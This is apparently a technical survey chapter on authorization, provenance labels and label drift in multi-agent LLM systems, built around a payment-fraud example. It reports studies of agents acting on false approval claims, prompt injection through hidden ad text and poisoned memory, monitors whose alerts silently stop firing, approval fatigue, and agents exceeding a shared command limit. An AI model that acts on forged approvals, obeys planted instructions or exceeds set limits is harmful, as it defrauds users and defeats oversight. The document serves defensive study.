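### Speaking, authorising and acting

An agent that relays an approval may not have the authority to give one, and neither relaying nor giving approval makes an agent able to send money. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) modelled communication, authorization and execution separately in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* A communication graph shows who can send messages to whom. An authorization structure lists which groups can permit an action by signing together, such as any two of three managers. An execution graph shows who can request the action and whether the tool checks the signatures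 before carrying it out.

To be valid, a proof of approval has to match the claim, the requested action, the object, its version and the scope. It must also be recent and carry signatures from one of the permitted sets. Zhu and colleagues call the size of the smallest such set the authority cut:

κ = min |Q|

where Q ranges over the permitted sets of signers. The cut is 1 if a single manager can approve and 2 if any two of three must sign. It gives the number of signers an attacker has to control to produce a valid proof of a false claim.

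The experiments used pairs of simulated tasks, such as a $100 reimbursement with a message that it had been approved. The message was true in one version and false in the other, but the two versions looked identical to the model, so the results show how readily it relied on the message.

Changing the route of a message made little difference if its final wording stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons across four models showed a clear effect of 10 percentage points or more. When the agents along the route could rewrite the message, ten comparisons showed an effect that large. In one setting, switching routes cut actions on false claims by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 but raised them by 6.7 points for Llama 4 Maverick. No effect appeared in as many as three models.

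Zhu and colleagues then changed the information about a message's source. None of the versions authorised the action. The table shows how often each model chose to act when the claim was false.

| Cue attached to the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Wording that suggests authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Verified identity of the source | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
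| Outdated or out-of-scope source details | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Details unrelated to authority | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

The verified identity made Nemotron stop acting on true claims as well as false ones, so it became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. Nemotron also responded strongly to unrelated details, so it is hard to tell whether the identity caused the change. In an earlier experiment with 24 tasks, a message that combined a verified identity with delegated authority made both Claude and Nemotron at least 33 points more likely to act on false claims, with similar increases for true ones. Developers can't assume that adding detail to an approval message will help a model judge whether its claims are true.

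A check at the tool works however the model interprets the message. When the proof was invalid, Nemotron requested the action in 52.1% of trials and Llama in 54.2%, but the tool carried out none of these requests. Zhu and colleagues point out that this result follows from the design, since the tool had to reject every invalid proof. A monitor that counted only completed payments would not record these requests.

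The tool can't check whether a validly signed claim is true. In a test with Llama, the tool acted on every false claim when an attacker controlled enough signers, and on none when the attacker controlled too few. Only Llama took part because Claude and Nemotron had failed a preliminary check of their behaviour. The test shows how a valid proof can carry a false claim, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Requiring a proof to be recent doesn't solve the problem, because the requirement applies to the signature and not to the facts behind it.

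Zhu and colleagues assume that honest signers never sign unsupported false claims. Drift can break this assumption without an attacker. Suppose two agents must sign every payment, and an update makes both treat approval of a supplier as approval of each of its invoices. Both sign for invoice 340 in good faith, although nobody approved it, and the tool receives a valid proof. The authority cut is still 2, but a single rule change caused both false signatures. Requiring more signatures helps only if the signers don't share a misreading, and it can also keep models from acting on true claims. Under the two-of-three rule, Claude acted on just 0.8% of them.

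### Whether fixed permissions fail

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey from December 2025, see a more general fault in how systems grant authority to agents. They describe an agent's work as a chain:

belief → intention → permission → action

An agent forms a belief from the text it reads, such as "the manager approved this invoice". It then decides to pay, and the system checks its permissions before the payment goes out. These permissions are usually fixed in advance, while the agent's reliability changes with what it reads. An agent misled by a false email keeps the same right to pay. The survey calls this the trust–authorization mismatch.

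The proposed remedy is to compare trust with risk before each action:

safety margin = (trust in the belief × trust in the intention) / risk of the action

If the margin is high the action goes ahead, if it is moderate the system asks the user, and if it is low the system blocks the action.

One case study concerns the Doubao AI Phone, which has a built-in AI agent. In December 2025, services such as WeChat and Alipay reportedly froze users' accounts because the agent tapped the screen inhumanly fast while trying to buy tickets. The agent had permission to tap, with no limit on speed. Shi and colleagues assign the attempt a margin of 0.2, well below their threshold of 1.2. But they put the risk at 0.9, so if no trust score can exceed 1, the highest possible margin is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and their rule would have blocked even a perfectly trusted purchase. A fixed limit on tapping speed would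 have addressed the problem directly.

The survey also offers a mathematical argument against fixed permissions, based on a hypothetical agent that runs an arbitrary program and deletes protected files only if the program finishes. A method that could always predict whether such an agent is safe would also determine whether any program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible. This rules out perfect prediction of every agent's behaviour, but a permission check doesn't need that, because it can refuse the deletion when the agent requests it, as the tool did with invalid proofs in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

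The success of the fixed policy in *MasDrift* also counts against the claim that permissions fail because they are fixed. That policy was specific to one request, whereas the phone's permission covered every tap in every app. The survey mainly criticises standing permissions like the phone's, which do leave a lot of opportunity for misuse. For instance, an agent with permission to read email can summarise meeting notes or find password-reset links. Tying the permission to a task removes much of this opportunity without making the permission depend on a changing score.

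A false belief is harder to handle. If the planner believes that the manager approved invoice 340, a permission to pay approved invoices lets the payment through, however precisely the company has set the limits. The survey identifies a real weakness here, and its proposal to consider where a belief came from could help. It tests this only on a simulated attack, in which hidden text in a web advertisement tells an agent to transfer money. Shi and colleagues assign low trust scores to the advertisement and the intention, which gives a margin of 0.027. Because they chose these scores themselves, the case illustrates the formula but doesn't show that a working system would arrive at similar numbers.

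A permission that depends on such a score can also drift with it. In the survey, trust in a belief depends partly on the model's certainty, which different models output on different scales. If the company replaces the planner's model with one that outputs 0.9 where the old one output 0.6, the safety margin rises by half, and a payment that used to need a manager's confirmation may go through without it.

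## Labels that record where information came from

Whether the planner should accept the claim that a manager approved an invoice depends partly on where the claim came from. A provenance label records that source, but systems often reduce the label to a single word such as "trusted" or "verified", which can stand for at least four different facts.

### Four meanings of "trusted"

Suppose an email from Hartwell arrives with new bank details.

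| Meaning | What it establishes about the new account number | What the payment system can do on this basis |
|---|---|---|
| The source is known | The email came from Hartwell's usual address | File the email under Hartwell and send it to whoever handles that supplier |
| The channel is secure | Nobody changed the number on its way to the reader agent | Skip comparing it with a second copy of the message |
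| Someone checked the content | Staff phoned Hartwell on a number already in the register and confirmed the account | Permit payment to the new account |
| A user typed it | Somebody in the accounts department entered the number | Treat the number as that person's instruction |

A criminal who takes over Hartwell's mailbox can send a false account number from a known source over a secure channel. An employee may then type that number into the system, so that a genuine instruction from the employee contains an account number supplied by the criminal. Staff can safely pay into an account whose number came from an unknown address if they have confirmed the number with Hartwell by phone.

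The payment system's "verified" label originally meant that the content had been checked. Since the analyst's update, it has at most suggested who the source is, which is enough to file the email but not to permit a payment.

### A history of the account number

A fuller record would let the planner see which of these facts it has. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model of provenance called PROV. It has three basic types:

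- An entity is a thing, such as an email or an account number.
- An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as extracting a number or making a phone call.
- An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. The term is broader than "AI agent".

In PROV terms, the new account number is an entity derived from the email, which is also an entity. The extraction is an activity that used the email and generated the number, and the reader is the agent associated with that activity. If staff phone Hartwell, the call is a second activity, associated with a named employee.

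Such a record would have exposed the drift in "verified", because every account verified before the update had a phone call in its history and those verified afterwards did not. The planner could also have checked for the call instead of relying on the analyst's label. But somebody still has to name the activities, and the meaning of a name such as "supplier confirmation" can drift too.

A history also shows what influenced a decision, which is different from what supports it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, gives the example of a false item in memory that causes an action but supports nothing. Similarly, Hartwell's email may cause the planner to pay a new account without being good evidence that the account belongs to Hartwell. The survey also found that few systems report protecting their records against tampering.

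### When trusted and untrusted inputs mix

Checking the full history of data before every tool call would be slow, so security designs often reduce that history to a short label, with fixed rules for combining labels. This approach is called information-flow control. An integrity label shows whether an outsider could have influenced the data, and a confidentiality label shows who may read it. A label that marks data as untrusted and stays with it through each step that uses it is also called taint.

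Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps: label the data, pass the labels on to anything derived from it, and check them before each tool call. Derived data gets the least upper bound of its sources' labels, which is the mildest label that is at least as restrictive as all of them. If "untrusted" is the more restrictive of two values, and ⊔ stands for combining them, the rule is

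trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

untrusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

Suppose the analyst reads the trusted supplier register and the untrusted email, then writes "the account matches the register". This sentence is untrusted because hidden instructions in the email could have caused the model to report a match. It stays untrusted even if the account does match, because the label records what could have influenced the sentence, not whether it is true.

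The rule can spread taint so widely that the label stops being useful, a problem called over-tainting. In May 2026, Microsoft added experimental integrity and confidentiality labels to Agent Framework, its library for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), once an untrusted item enters the model's context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it. The payment company receives all its invoices by email, so every run would be untrusted from the start. The payment tool would have to block every payment or send each one to a person for review, and the label would no longer separate risky payments from routine ones.

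One way to limit this is to keep untrusted text away from the main model. By default, Microsoft's framework replaces such text with a reference, and a second model without tools reads the text and answers questions about it. The answers are still untrusted, but a developer can restrict their form, such as to yes or no, which leaves an attacker little room to plant an instruction.

A system can also mark too little data as tainted. In Microsoft's framework, a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, whereas MCP's defaults treat a tool without hints as the worst case. If the developer forgets to label the tool that reads email, no payment run is ever marked untrusted. Microsoft is asking developers whether it should reverse this default.

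Developers could also derive trust labels from MCP's hints. Microsoft suggests marking the output of every open-world tool as untrusted. But if the mailbox tool's author has set openWorldHint to false, a host relying only on that hint would treat strangers' emails as trusted. The disagreement about what "external" means would then affect a provenance label as well as a permission label.

### Who may restore trust

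Because taint only accumulates, a useful system needs a step that turns untrusted data into trusted data. It also needs a rule for who may take that step, since otherwise an attacker could plant an instruction that gets an agent to do it. A sample policy from Microsoft applies this idea to confidential data. An agent may share the data more widely without asking a person only if nothing untrusted has entered its context, so an attacker's text can't trigger the release.

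GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, uses an ordered scale to filter what agents read there. GitHub ranks content as

merged > approved > unapproved > none > blocked

Code that a project has merged into its main version gets the highest level. The level of most other content depends on who wrote it, so a comment by a project's owner is "approved" and one by an occasional contributor is "unapproved". Everything in a private project is at least "approved" unless someone has blocked the author or refused the item.

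"Approved" therefore usually means the source is known, while "merged" means somebody with authority accepted the content. In the payment system, a label like GitHub's "approved" would justify filing an email but not paying the account listed in it. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* acknowledges that comments from an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account will still be labeled "approved".

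Maintainers can raise a single item to "approved" by adding a designated tag. Projects can also let them do this with an emoji reaction, by default a thumbs-up or a heart. The reaction counts only if it comes from an account at the "approved" level or above, and a thumbs-down from such an account overrides it.

These signals are easy to misread, because maintainers already use them for other purposes. Somebody who adds a heart to thank a commenter also marks the comment as fit for an agent to read. One of GitHub's examples accepts the tag "triaged", which usually means someone has sorted an issue. If a project adopts this setting, issues that already have the tag become "approved", even if nobody has checked them for planted instructions.

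Related products also use different rules. The labels that Microsoft and GitHub worked on together for GitHub's MCP server mark files from public projects as "untrusted", so a merged file in a public project can have the highest level in one system and the lowest in the other. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* applies the same four names, from "merged" to "none", to a whole run of an agent. It bases the label on the run's filter settings, so "approved" does not mean that somebody has approved the run's results.

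The program that enforces GitHub's filter would not detect such differences, because it compares tags as plain strings. Only the separate program that assigns the tags contains the rules for assigning them. This makes it easy to add a new source of data, since the enforcing program doesn't have to change. But if the new source assigns "approved" by a looser rule, the enforcing program will treat that tag the same as any other "approved" tag.

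### Eight academic designs

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins available by April 2026. They found eight academic designs for trust labels, but none of the production systems or plugins used such labels. The designs use four kinds of label.

| Kind of label | What it can express | Designs |
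|---|---|---|
| Two-valued | Trusted or untrusted | PFI, f-secure-IFC |
| Ordered | Levels, with a rule for combining any two | Fides, SafeFlow, PermissiveIFC |
| Capability | What the holder may do | CaMeL, AgentArmor |
| Several attributes | Capability, confidentiality and trust together | VerifiablySafe |

A two-valued label is the easiest to understand, but it can't distinguish an account number that is good enough to file from one that is good enough to send money to. A capability label such as "may be used as a payee" specifies the permitted use, so the consumer has less to infer. However, the developer has to anticipate each use, and a capability's name can mean different things in different services, as "payments.write" did.

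The designs also label different things. Fides and SafeFlow label data, while f-secure-IFC labels the channels that data arrives through. Labeling the mailbox takes one decision, but then Hartwell's genuine emails get the same label as a criminal's. Labeling each email separately could give them different labels, but only if someone or something can tell the emails apart.

Fides and SafeFlow spread labels by fixed rules, which give strong guarantees but tend to mark too much data as tainted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Fides, the basis of Microsoft's feature. According to the review, Fides blocked every planted instruction in its benchmark tests. PermissiveIFC passes on a label only if the input actually affected the output. It matches the fixed rules in at least 85% of cases and taints much less data, but it doesn't provide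 their guarantees. PFI doesn't spread labels, so people have to label everything by hand. The review classes CaMeL as a design in which the model carries the constraints from tool to tool, which is less work for users but offers weaker protection.

The finding of no production use is narrow because Wang and colleagues relied on public documentation and counted only mechanisms that involve people. For example, they excluded Salesforce's platform, which labels data internally, because users never see the labels. The finding is also out of date, because Agent Framework, one of the 21 systems reviewed, gained labels a month after the review's cut-off.

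Wang and colleagues suggest that adoption is lacking because people find it natural to judge whether an action is risky but not whether a data source is trustworthy. They doubt that the effort of labeling is the reason, because even the designs that require little labeling had no production users. The usual delay between research and product may also explain part of it. Fides went from paper to product in about a year, and in Microsoft's version developers set the labels, so end users don't have to think about data sources.

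### Several tags at one trust level

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) proposes an agent memory with two trust levels. The trusted level contains four kinds of text, each with its own tag: text the user typed, text the user confirmed, text that enough other users confirmed, and notes the agent wrote itself. All tool outputs and anything the user pastes are untrusted. The main model receives only a placeholder in place of untrusted text.

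In PerMIT, trust "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness". If an employee pastes the account number from a fraudulent email, the system asks for confirmation before making a payment. If she types the same number herself, the system labels it trusted and makes the payment without asking. Both labels are correct by PerMIT's definitions, but a developer who took "trusted" to mean "checked" would wrongly assume that the typed number had been verified.

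The four tags also carry different authority. Tools that only read data accept anything at the trusted level. A sensitive tool, such as one that makes payments, needs a new confirmation unless the user typed the text or the user or community already confirmed it for that tool. So the agent can use its own note of Hartwell's account number in a search, but needs confirmation before using it in a payment. If a developer added a payment tool that checked only the trust level, the agent could authorise payments with its own notes.

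To restore trust, PerMIT shows the user the exact text, its source and the tool that will use it. If the user accepts, the system stores a new trusted copy for that tool and keeps the untrusted original, so no stored item ever changes its label. But the confirmation has no time limit and isn't tied to the purpose of the call, so an account number confirmed for one invoice also works for the next, much as Hartwell's approval did.

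Jiang and colleagues proved that untrusted text in memory can reach a sensitive tool only through such a confirmation, and a computer checked the proof for the single-user version. They also tested four models on attacks that plant an instruction in memory and trigger it in a later session. No attack succeeded when a language model decided what to confirm. When the system confirmed everything, up to 10% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model tested. Much of the protection in this test therefore came from keeping untrusted text away from the main model, and the confirmation step stopped the remaining attacks.

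Community confirmation is harder to assess. In a trial with up to 90 agents, an item needed ten confirmations, and none of 12 planted instructions got that many. But all the agents in a run used models from one family, and Jiang and colleagues found in their own simulations that the risk rises when reviewers make the same mistakes.

### When models carry the tags

PerMIT's software assigns and stores its tags. Many agent systems instead ask the model to copy provenance into its next message. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) measured how well this works. Their November experiment passed claims through five stages, each a fresh call to a model. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and were all labeled "not enough info", meaning the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts them. Cao and Dou don't state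 the number of claims, but their percentages fit 500, each run with three random seeds.

The experiment used five small open models: Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Granite 3.3 (8 billion parameters each), Mistral Instruct (7 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). In the homogeneous setting, one model handled all five stages, and the results are averaged over the five models. In the mixed setting, each model handled one stage, always in the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Granite. Every agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one, although the experiment included no verification.

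In the baseline, agents received only the previous agent's text. In the other condition, they also received a record of the claim's support status, source, evidence and path so far, and had to return it with the claim in a structured format. A separate language model judged whether each output still meant the same as the original claim.

| Stage | One model: meaning kept, text only | One model: meaning kept, with record | One model: record kept | Mixed: meaning kept, text only | Mixed: meaning kept, with record | Mixed: record kept |
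|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.73% | 98.07% | 90.51% | 93.53% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 68.91% | 97.25% | 84.32% | 90.33% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 65.84% | 97.13% | 91.92% | 79.27% | 100% | 99.67% |
| 4 | 63.99% | 96.97% | 93.57% | 41.60% | 95.80% | 64.60% |
| 5 | 62.67% | 96.95% | 91.45% | 31.33% | 95.73% | 99.93% |

With the record, 97% of claims kept their meaning at the last stage of the homogeneous chains, compared with 63% in the baseline. Unsupported additions fell from 31% to 2% of each output. Some of this improvement may come from the structured format, which gives the model a claim field to copy, rather than from the provenance in the record. Cao and Dou leave the separate effects of the framework's parts to future work.

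At every stage of the homogeneous chains, more outputs kept the claim's meaning (about 97% or more) than its provenance record (84% to 94%). The gap was widest at the mixed chain's fourth stage, where Mistral kept the meaning in 95.8% of outputs but the full record in only 64.6%. When a claim is faithful but its record is damaged, nothing in the wording looks wrong, and a consumer may miss that the evidence for the claim was insufficient.

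However, the measure of preserved records is stricter than the measure of preserved meaning. A record counted as preserved only if it passed five checks, including one for valid formatting, so a misplaced bracket counted as a loss even if the support status was correct. The judgment of meaning allowed for rewording. Mistral's low score may also be partly due to its position in the chain, since Cao and Dou tested only one order.

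The percentages for the record also overstate how often it survived the whole chain. Each stage was scored against the record it received, so Granite's 99.93% doesn't mean the original record reached the end that often. In the mixed setting, at most 64.6% of chains could have kept it intact at every stage. In the homogeneous setting, the stage results imply that between 52% and 84% did, or about 60% if losses at different stages were independent.

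A system can avoid copying errors by using ordinary code, instead of the model, to record where information came from. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), code creates every source identifier, and models may change the content but not the identifiers. When a model produces a summary, the code lists every record the model received, and the system holds back any output with missing or extra provenance. The list doesn't show which records the model relied on, so a summary of twenty emails will have twenty sources even if only one of them mattered.

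## How drifting labels weaken human oversight

The person in the accounts department is the last safeguard in the payment system. She can't read every email and message, so labels largely determine which payments she sees, what her dashboard counts and what she can reconstruct after a loss. If a label drifts and she doesn't get a prompt she should have received, she may see no sign of a problem, because she also gets no prompt for payments that don't need one.

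### A prompt that never appears

Because the payment tool is labeled "non-destructive", the host shows no warning before a payment. If the receiving account belongs to a criminal, the money is sent before anyone can refuse. This can happen with ordinary software, since Yao and colleagues found that in most pairings of an application with a destructive tool, the tool runs without a person's approval by default.

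Users also turn prompts off themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

A label that drifts towards caution can therefore also reduce oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks a reviewer five times with one that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit and lets a malicious action through. If an update made the host treat every ledger entry as destructive, the accounts department might click "always allow".

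Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. A tool that learns from past approvals which prompts to skip would treat these clicks as a sign of trust, even though the user only wanted to get on with the work.

Fewer prompts don't always mean less oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. However, a person can interrupt an action only while it is under way, and a bank transfer may be over in a second.

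### An alert that never fires

Suppose the monitor alerts the accounts department when a payment's risk score exceeds 0.8. The old model scored fraudulent payments at about 0.9, and its replacement scores them at about 0.6. The new model may distinguish fraudulent payments from honest ones just as well, but no payment scores above 0.8, so staff receive no alerts and could easily conclude that there is little fraud.

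OpenAI's moderation service scores text and images for 13 categories of harmful content. Its guide, *Moderation*, warns that rules developers have built on these scores "may need recalibration over time" because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service.

A low score can also mean that the service didn't check. Seven of the 13 categories, including harassment, cover only text, so an image sent without text scores 0 in all seven. A monitor that treats 0 as harmless would pass a photograph of a threatening letter. It can avoid this error by checking a separate field that lists the kinds of input each score applies to.

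Gateway software between the moderation service and the monitor can make a label's meaning drift further. According to *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails*, the documentation for one gateway, setting a threshold for any category makes the gateway ignore all categories without one, even if OpenAI flags the content. An operator who sets only a strict threshold for violence therefore turns off the other twelve checks.

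### Dashboards and audit logs

A dashboard might show that 97% of this month's payments went to "verified" accounts, the same as last year. Last year, staff phoned all of those suppliers to confirm their accounts. This year, for most invoices the analyst only matched names, and the dashboard counts both checks as "verified". The steady percentage is reassuring even though it no longer measures how many suppliers confirmed their accounts.

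Software that converts different checks to one format makes such sums easy. A library described in Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation* reduces OpenAI's 13 scores to a single "score", the highest of them. A dashboard could average this with the score from a tool that checks for one kind of harm, but taking the highest of 13 scores raises the chance of a false alarm. If each score had an independent 1% chance of crossing a threshold on a harmless message, the highest would cross it about 12% of the time.

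The library's documentation also calls the scores calibrated probabilities. OpenAI's current guide describes them only as the model's confidence. An earlier definition, quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned developers not to interpret them as probabilities.

The same thread shows how an audit log can become hard to interpret. The thread quotes a definition of "flagged" as content that the model classifies as violating OpenAI's usage policies, whereas the current guide defines it as potentially harmful content. An auditor who finds more flagged messages this year can't tell from the label whether users' behaviour has changed or only the definition. The model's name may not help either, because in the guide's sample response it is "omni-moderation-latest", which doesn't identify a version.

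The payment company would have this problem after a fraud. Its log would show that the account was "verified", but the auditor would need to know which rule the analyst used that day. She couldn't find out if the team had overwritten the old rule and kept no record of when it changed. Some changes of meaning cause damage within the hour, as when the trading firm Knight Capital reused an old software flag in 2012, but a log can be impossible to interpret for years before anyone needs it.

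### What a summary can safely allow

A person or program that sees only a label has to act on a summary of what happened. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, works out what such a checker can safely accept. Let x be a situation, C(x) the set of actions that are valid in it, and z the summary that the checker sees. The actions it can safely accept are

B(z) = ⋂ C(x), taken over every situation x with summary z

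The symbol ⋂ stands for what the sets have in common, so an action is safe to accept only if it is valid in every situation that would produce the same summary.

Suppose the payment company labels invoices "reviewed" whether a person or a language model checked them. Its policy requires a person to review large payments to new accounts.

| What happened | File the invoice | Pay €400 to a known supplier | Pay €9,000 to a new account |
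|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| A model reviewed it | Valid | Valid | Not valid |
| The checker sees only "reviewed" | Safe to accept | Safe to accept | Not safe to accept |

When one label covers both review by a person and review by a model, a checker that accepts it for large payments will sometimes approve a payment that only a model has reviewed. If the checker rejects the label, it also blocks payments that a person has properly reviewed. Heng proves that a checker can judge every request correctly only if its summary never merges two situations with different valid actions. The company could avoid merging these two by splitting the label into "reviewed by a person" and "reviewed by a model".

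This ambiguity is realistic. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer a language model as the only alternative to asking the user, and that Claude Code's auto mode has a model decide every approval.

The formula also shows how drift makes a check unsafe even when the check doesn't change. On launch day only people reviewed invoices, so accepting the large payment was safe. Once the company adds automatic review, invoices reviewed automatically get the same label. Fewer actions are then safe for that label, but the checker still accepts all the old ones.

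Heng simulated something similar in 200 purchasing projects whose rules changed two or three times, for instance to require a special approval for hazardous goods. A checker that kept its old rules and fields accepted 3,961 invalid actions. With the new rules but the old fields, it accepted no invalid actions but blocked 2,618 valid ones, about 24% of the valid actions that a checker with every available field would have allowed.

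People who approve actions face the same limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

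### Why more reasoning does not help

Even with a stronger model and more time to think, the company's checker would still receive the word "reviewed" whether a person or another model did the reviewing, so it would have no basis for treating the two invoices differently. Asking a second agent that sees the same label, or having several agents debate it, wouldn't reveal who did the reviewing.

Heng proves that if k situations look identical and each requires a different action, no strategy, even a randomized one, can guarantee a success rate above 1/k. If ten such situations produce the same dashboard reading, the guaranteed success rate is at most 10%.

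The result doesn't apply if one action is acceptable in every situation, such as holding the payment and asking who reviewed the invoice. It also requires the inputs to be identical. If the message shows that the review took two seconds, a careful checker could infer that a model did it, and then reasoning helps.

Heng tested the idea on the model GPT-6 Sol, using 40 pairs of tasks. Each task was a log of 60 events in which three teams changed, reversed and restored a shared setting, and the model had to name the current version. The last event was visible in one task of each pair but hidden in the other, where its absence left three equally possible answers.

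| Help given to the model | Correct with the event visible | Correct with the event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five answers | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| A search tool that can't reveal the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A search tool that can reveal the event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
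| One sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

None of the low scores is significantly above chance, about 13 of 40. The design explains much of this pattern, because the prompts were identical whichever answer was right and the sentence in the last row reveals the answer. The experiment is more useful for showing that the model was able to do the task and lacked only one fact.

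The model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when the event was hidden, so in this case a consumer could have detected the gap. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 5.5, behaved differently in a repeat with 80 new tasks. It got at most 6 right without the missing fact, because in 76 tasks it named the version from before the hidden event. Someone who remembers when "reviewed" always meant reviewed by a person could make the same kind of mistake by assuming it still does.

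### Showing a limit and enforcing it

Supplying a missing fact solves the problem, but agents may ignore a limit even when they can see exactly how close they are to it. Heng gave a team of three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) a programming task with a shared limit of 20 command runs.

| Version of the team | Runs of the experiment that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
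| Team that sees the live count | 4 of 5 |
| Team whose software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 |

Showing the agents the count reduced the median number of commands from 70 to 29, which was still above the limit of 20. Enforcing the limit stopped every run at exactly 20 commands without lowering average progress on the task. Fixed quotas of 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier also prevented violations in all five runs.

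These figures come from five runs per version on one task with one model, so they can't give a reliable violation rate. However, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between enforcing the limit and only showing the count (p = 0.024).

An earlier attempt at the experiment is closer to semantic drift. Heng's first guard made no difference in 27 runs across three tasks, with ordinary and guarded teams each fully passing one run in nine. The guard, the task and the grading program counted different things. The guard worked as written, but it monitored an internal ledger that the task already limited, while teams issued between 22 and 67 shell commands against a limit of 20.

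The payment company could make this mistake by capping payments to accounts without the "verified" label. After the analyst's update, the cap would still apply to every account without the label, but it would no longer cover accounts that no supplier had confirmed.

### The 2018 Uber crash

A fatal accident that predates language-model agents shows how one component's labels can cause both another component and a human overseer to fail. On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

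One part of the car's software classed each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software then predicted the object's path from its class and earlier positions. But if the class changed, the software ignored the positions from before the change. It treated anything classed as "other" as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
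|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

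The software tracked the woman until the crash, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road. When it finally predicted a collision, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. It alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

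The discarded history was one cause among several. The software never classed the woman as a pedestrian, and it couldn't assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who wasn't near a crosswalk. The NTSB also criticised Uber for reducing the crew from two operators to one, rarely checking on the operators, and disabling the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. In Uber's simulation, a newer version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, but it included other changes, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history.

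This was label instability between components, the reverse of drift, because the meanings of "vehicle" and "bicycle" stayed the same while the label on one object kept changing. In both problems, the component that produces a label and the component that uses it interpret it differently. When the object classifier assigned a new class, it was revising its estimate of something it was still tracking, but path prediction treated the change as the arrival of a new object. In the payment system, the equivalent would be a planner that discards a supplier's fraud warnings whenever the analyst moves the supplier to another category.

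### Responsibility in teams of agents

Uber relied on an operator to catch what the software missed. In a team of only agents, nobody may be responsible for checking the whole system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) measured in *Aligning AI Teams* how much a collection can differ from its individual agents.

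In one experiment, either a single agent or a team wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could meet both targets. With some models, the teams' programs caught far fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 or less with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6.

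Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffused responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix harmful results they saw. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program worked better, as did having the manager write a safety specification for all the coders before dividing up the work.

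The table shows the gain over the ordinary team, averaged across five models. The second task was a news recommender that had to limit misinformation. "Explained" is the share of the gain that disappears after controlling for whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

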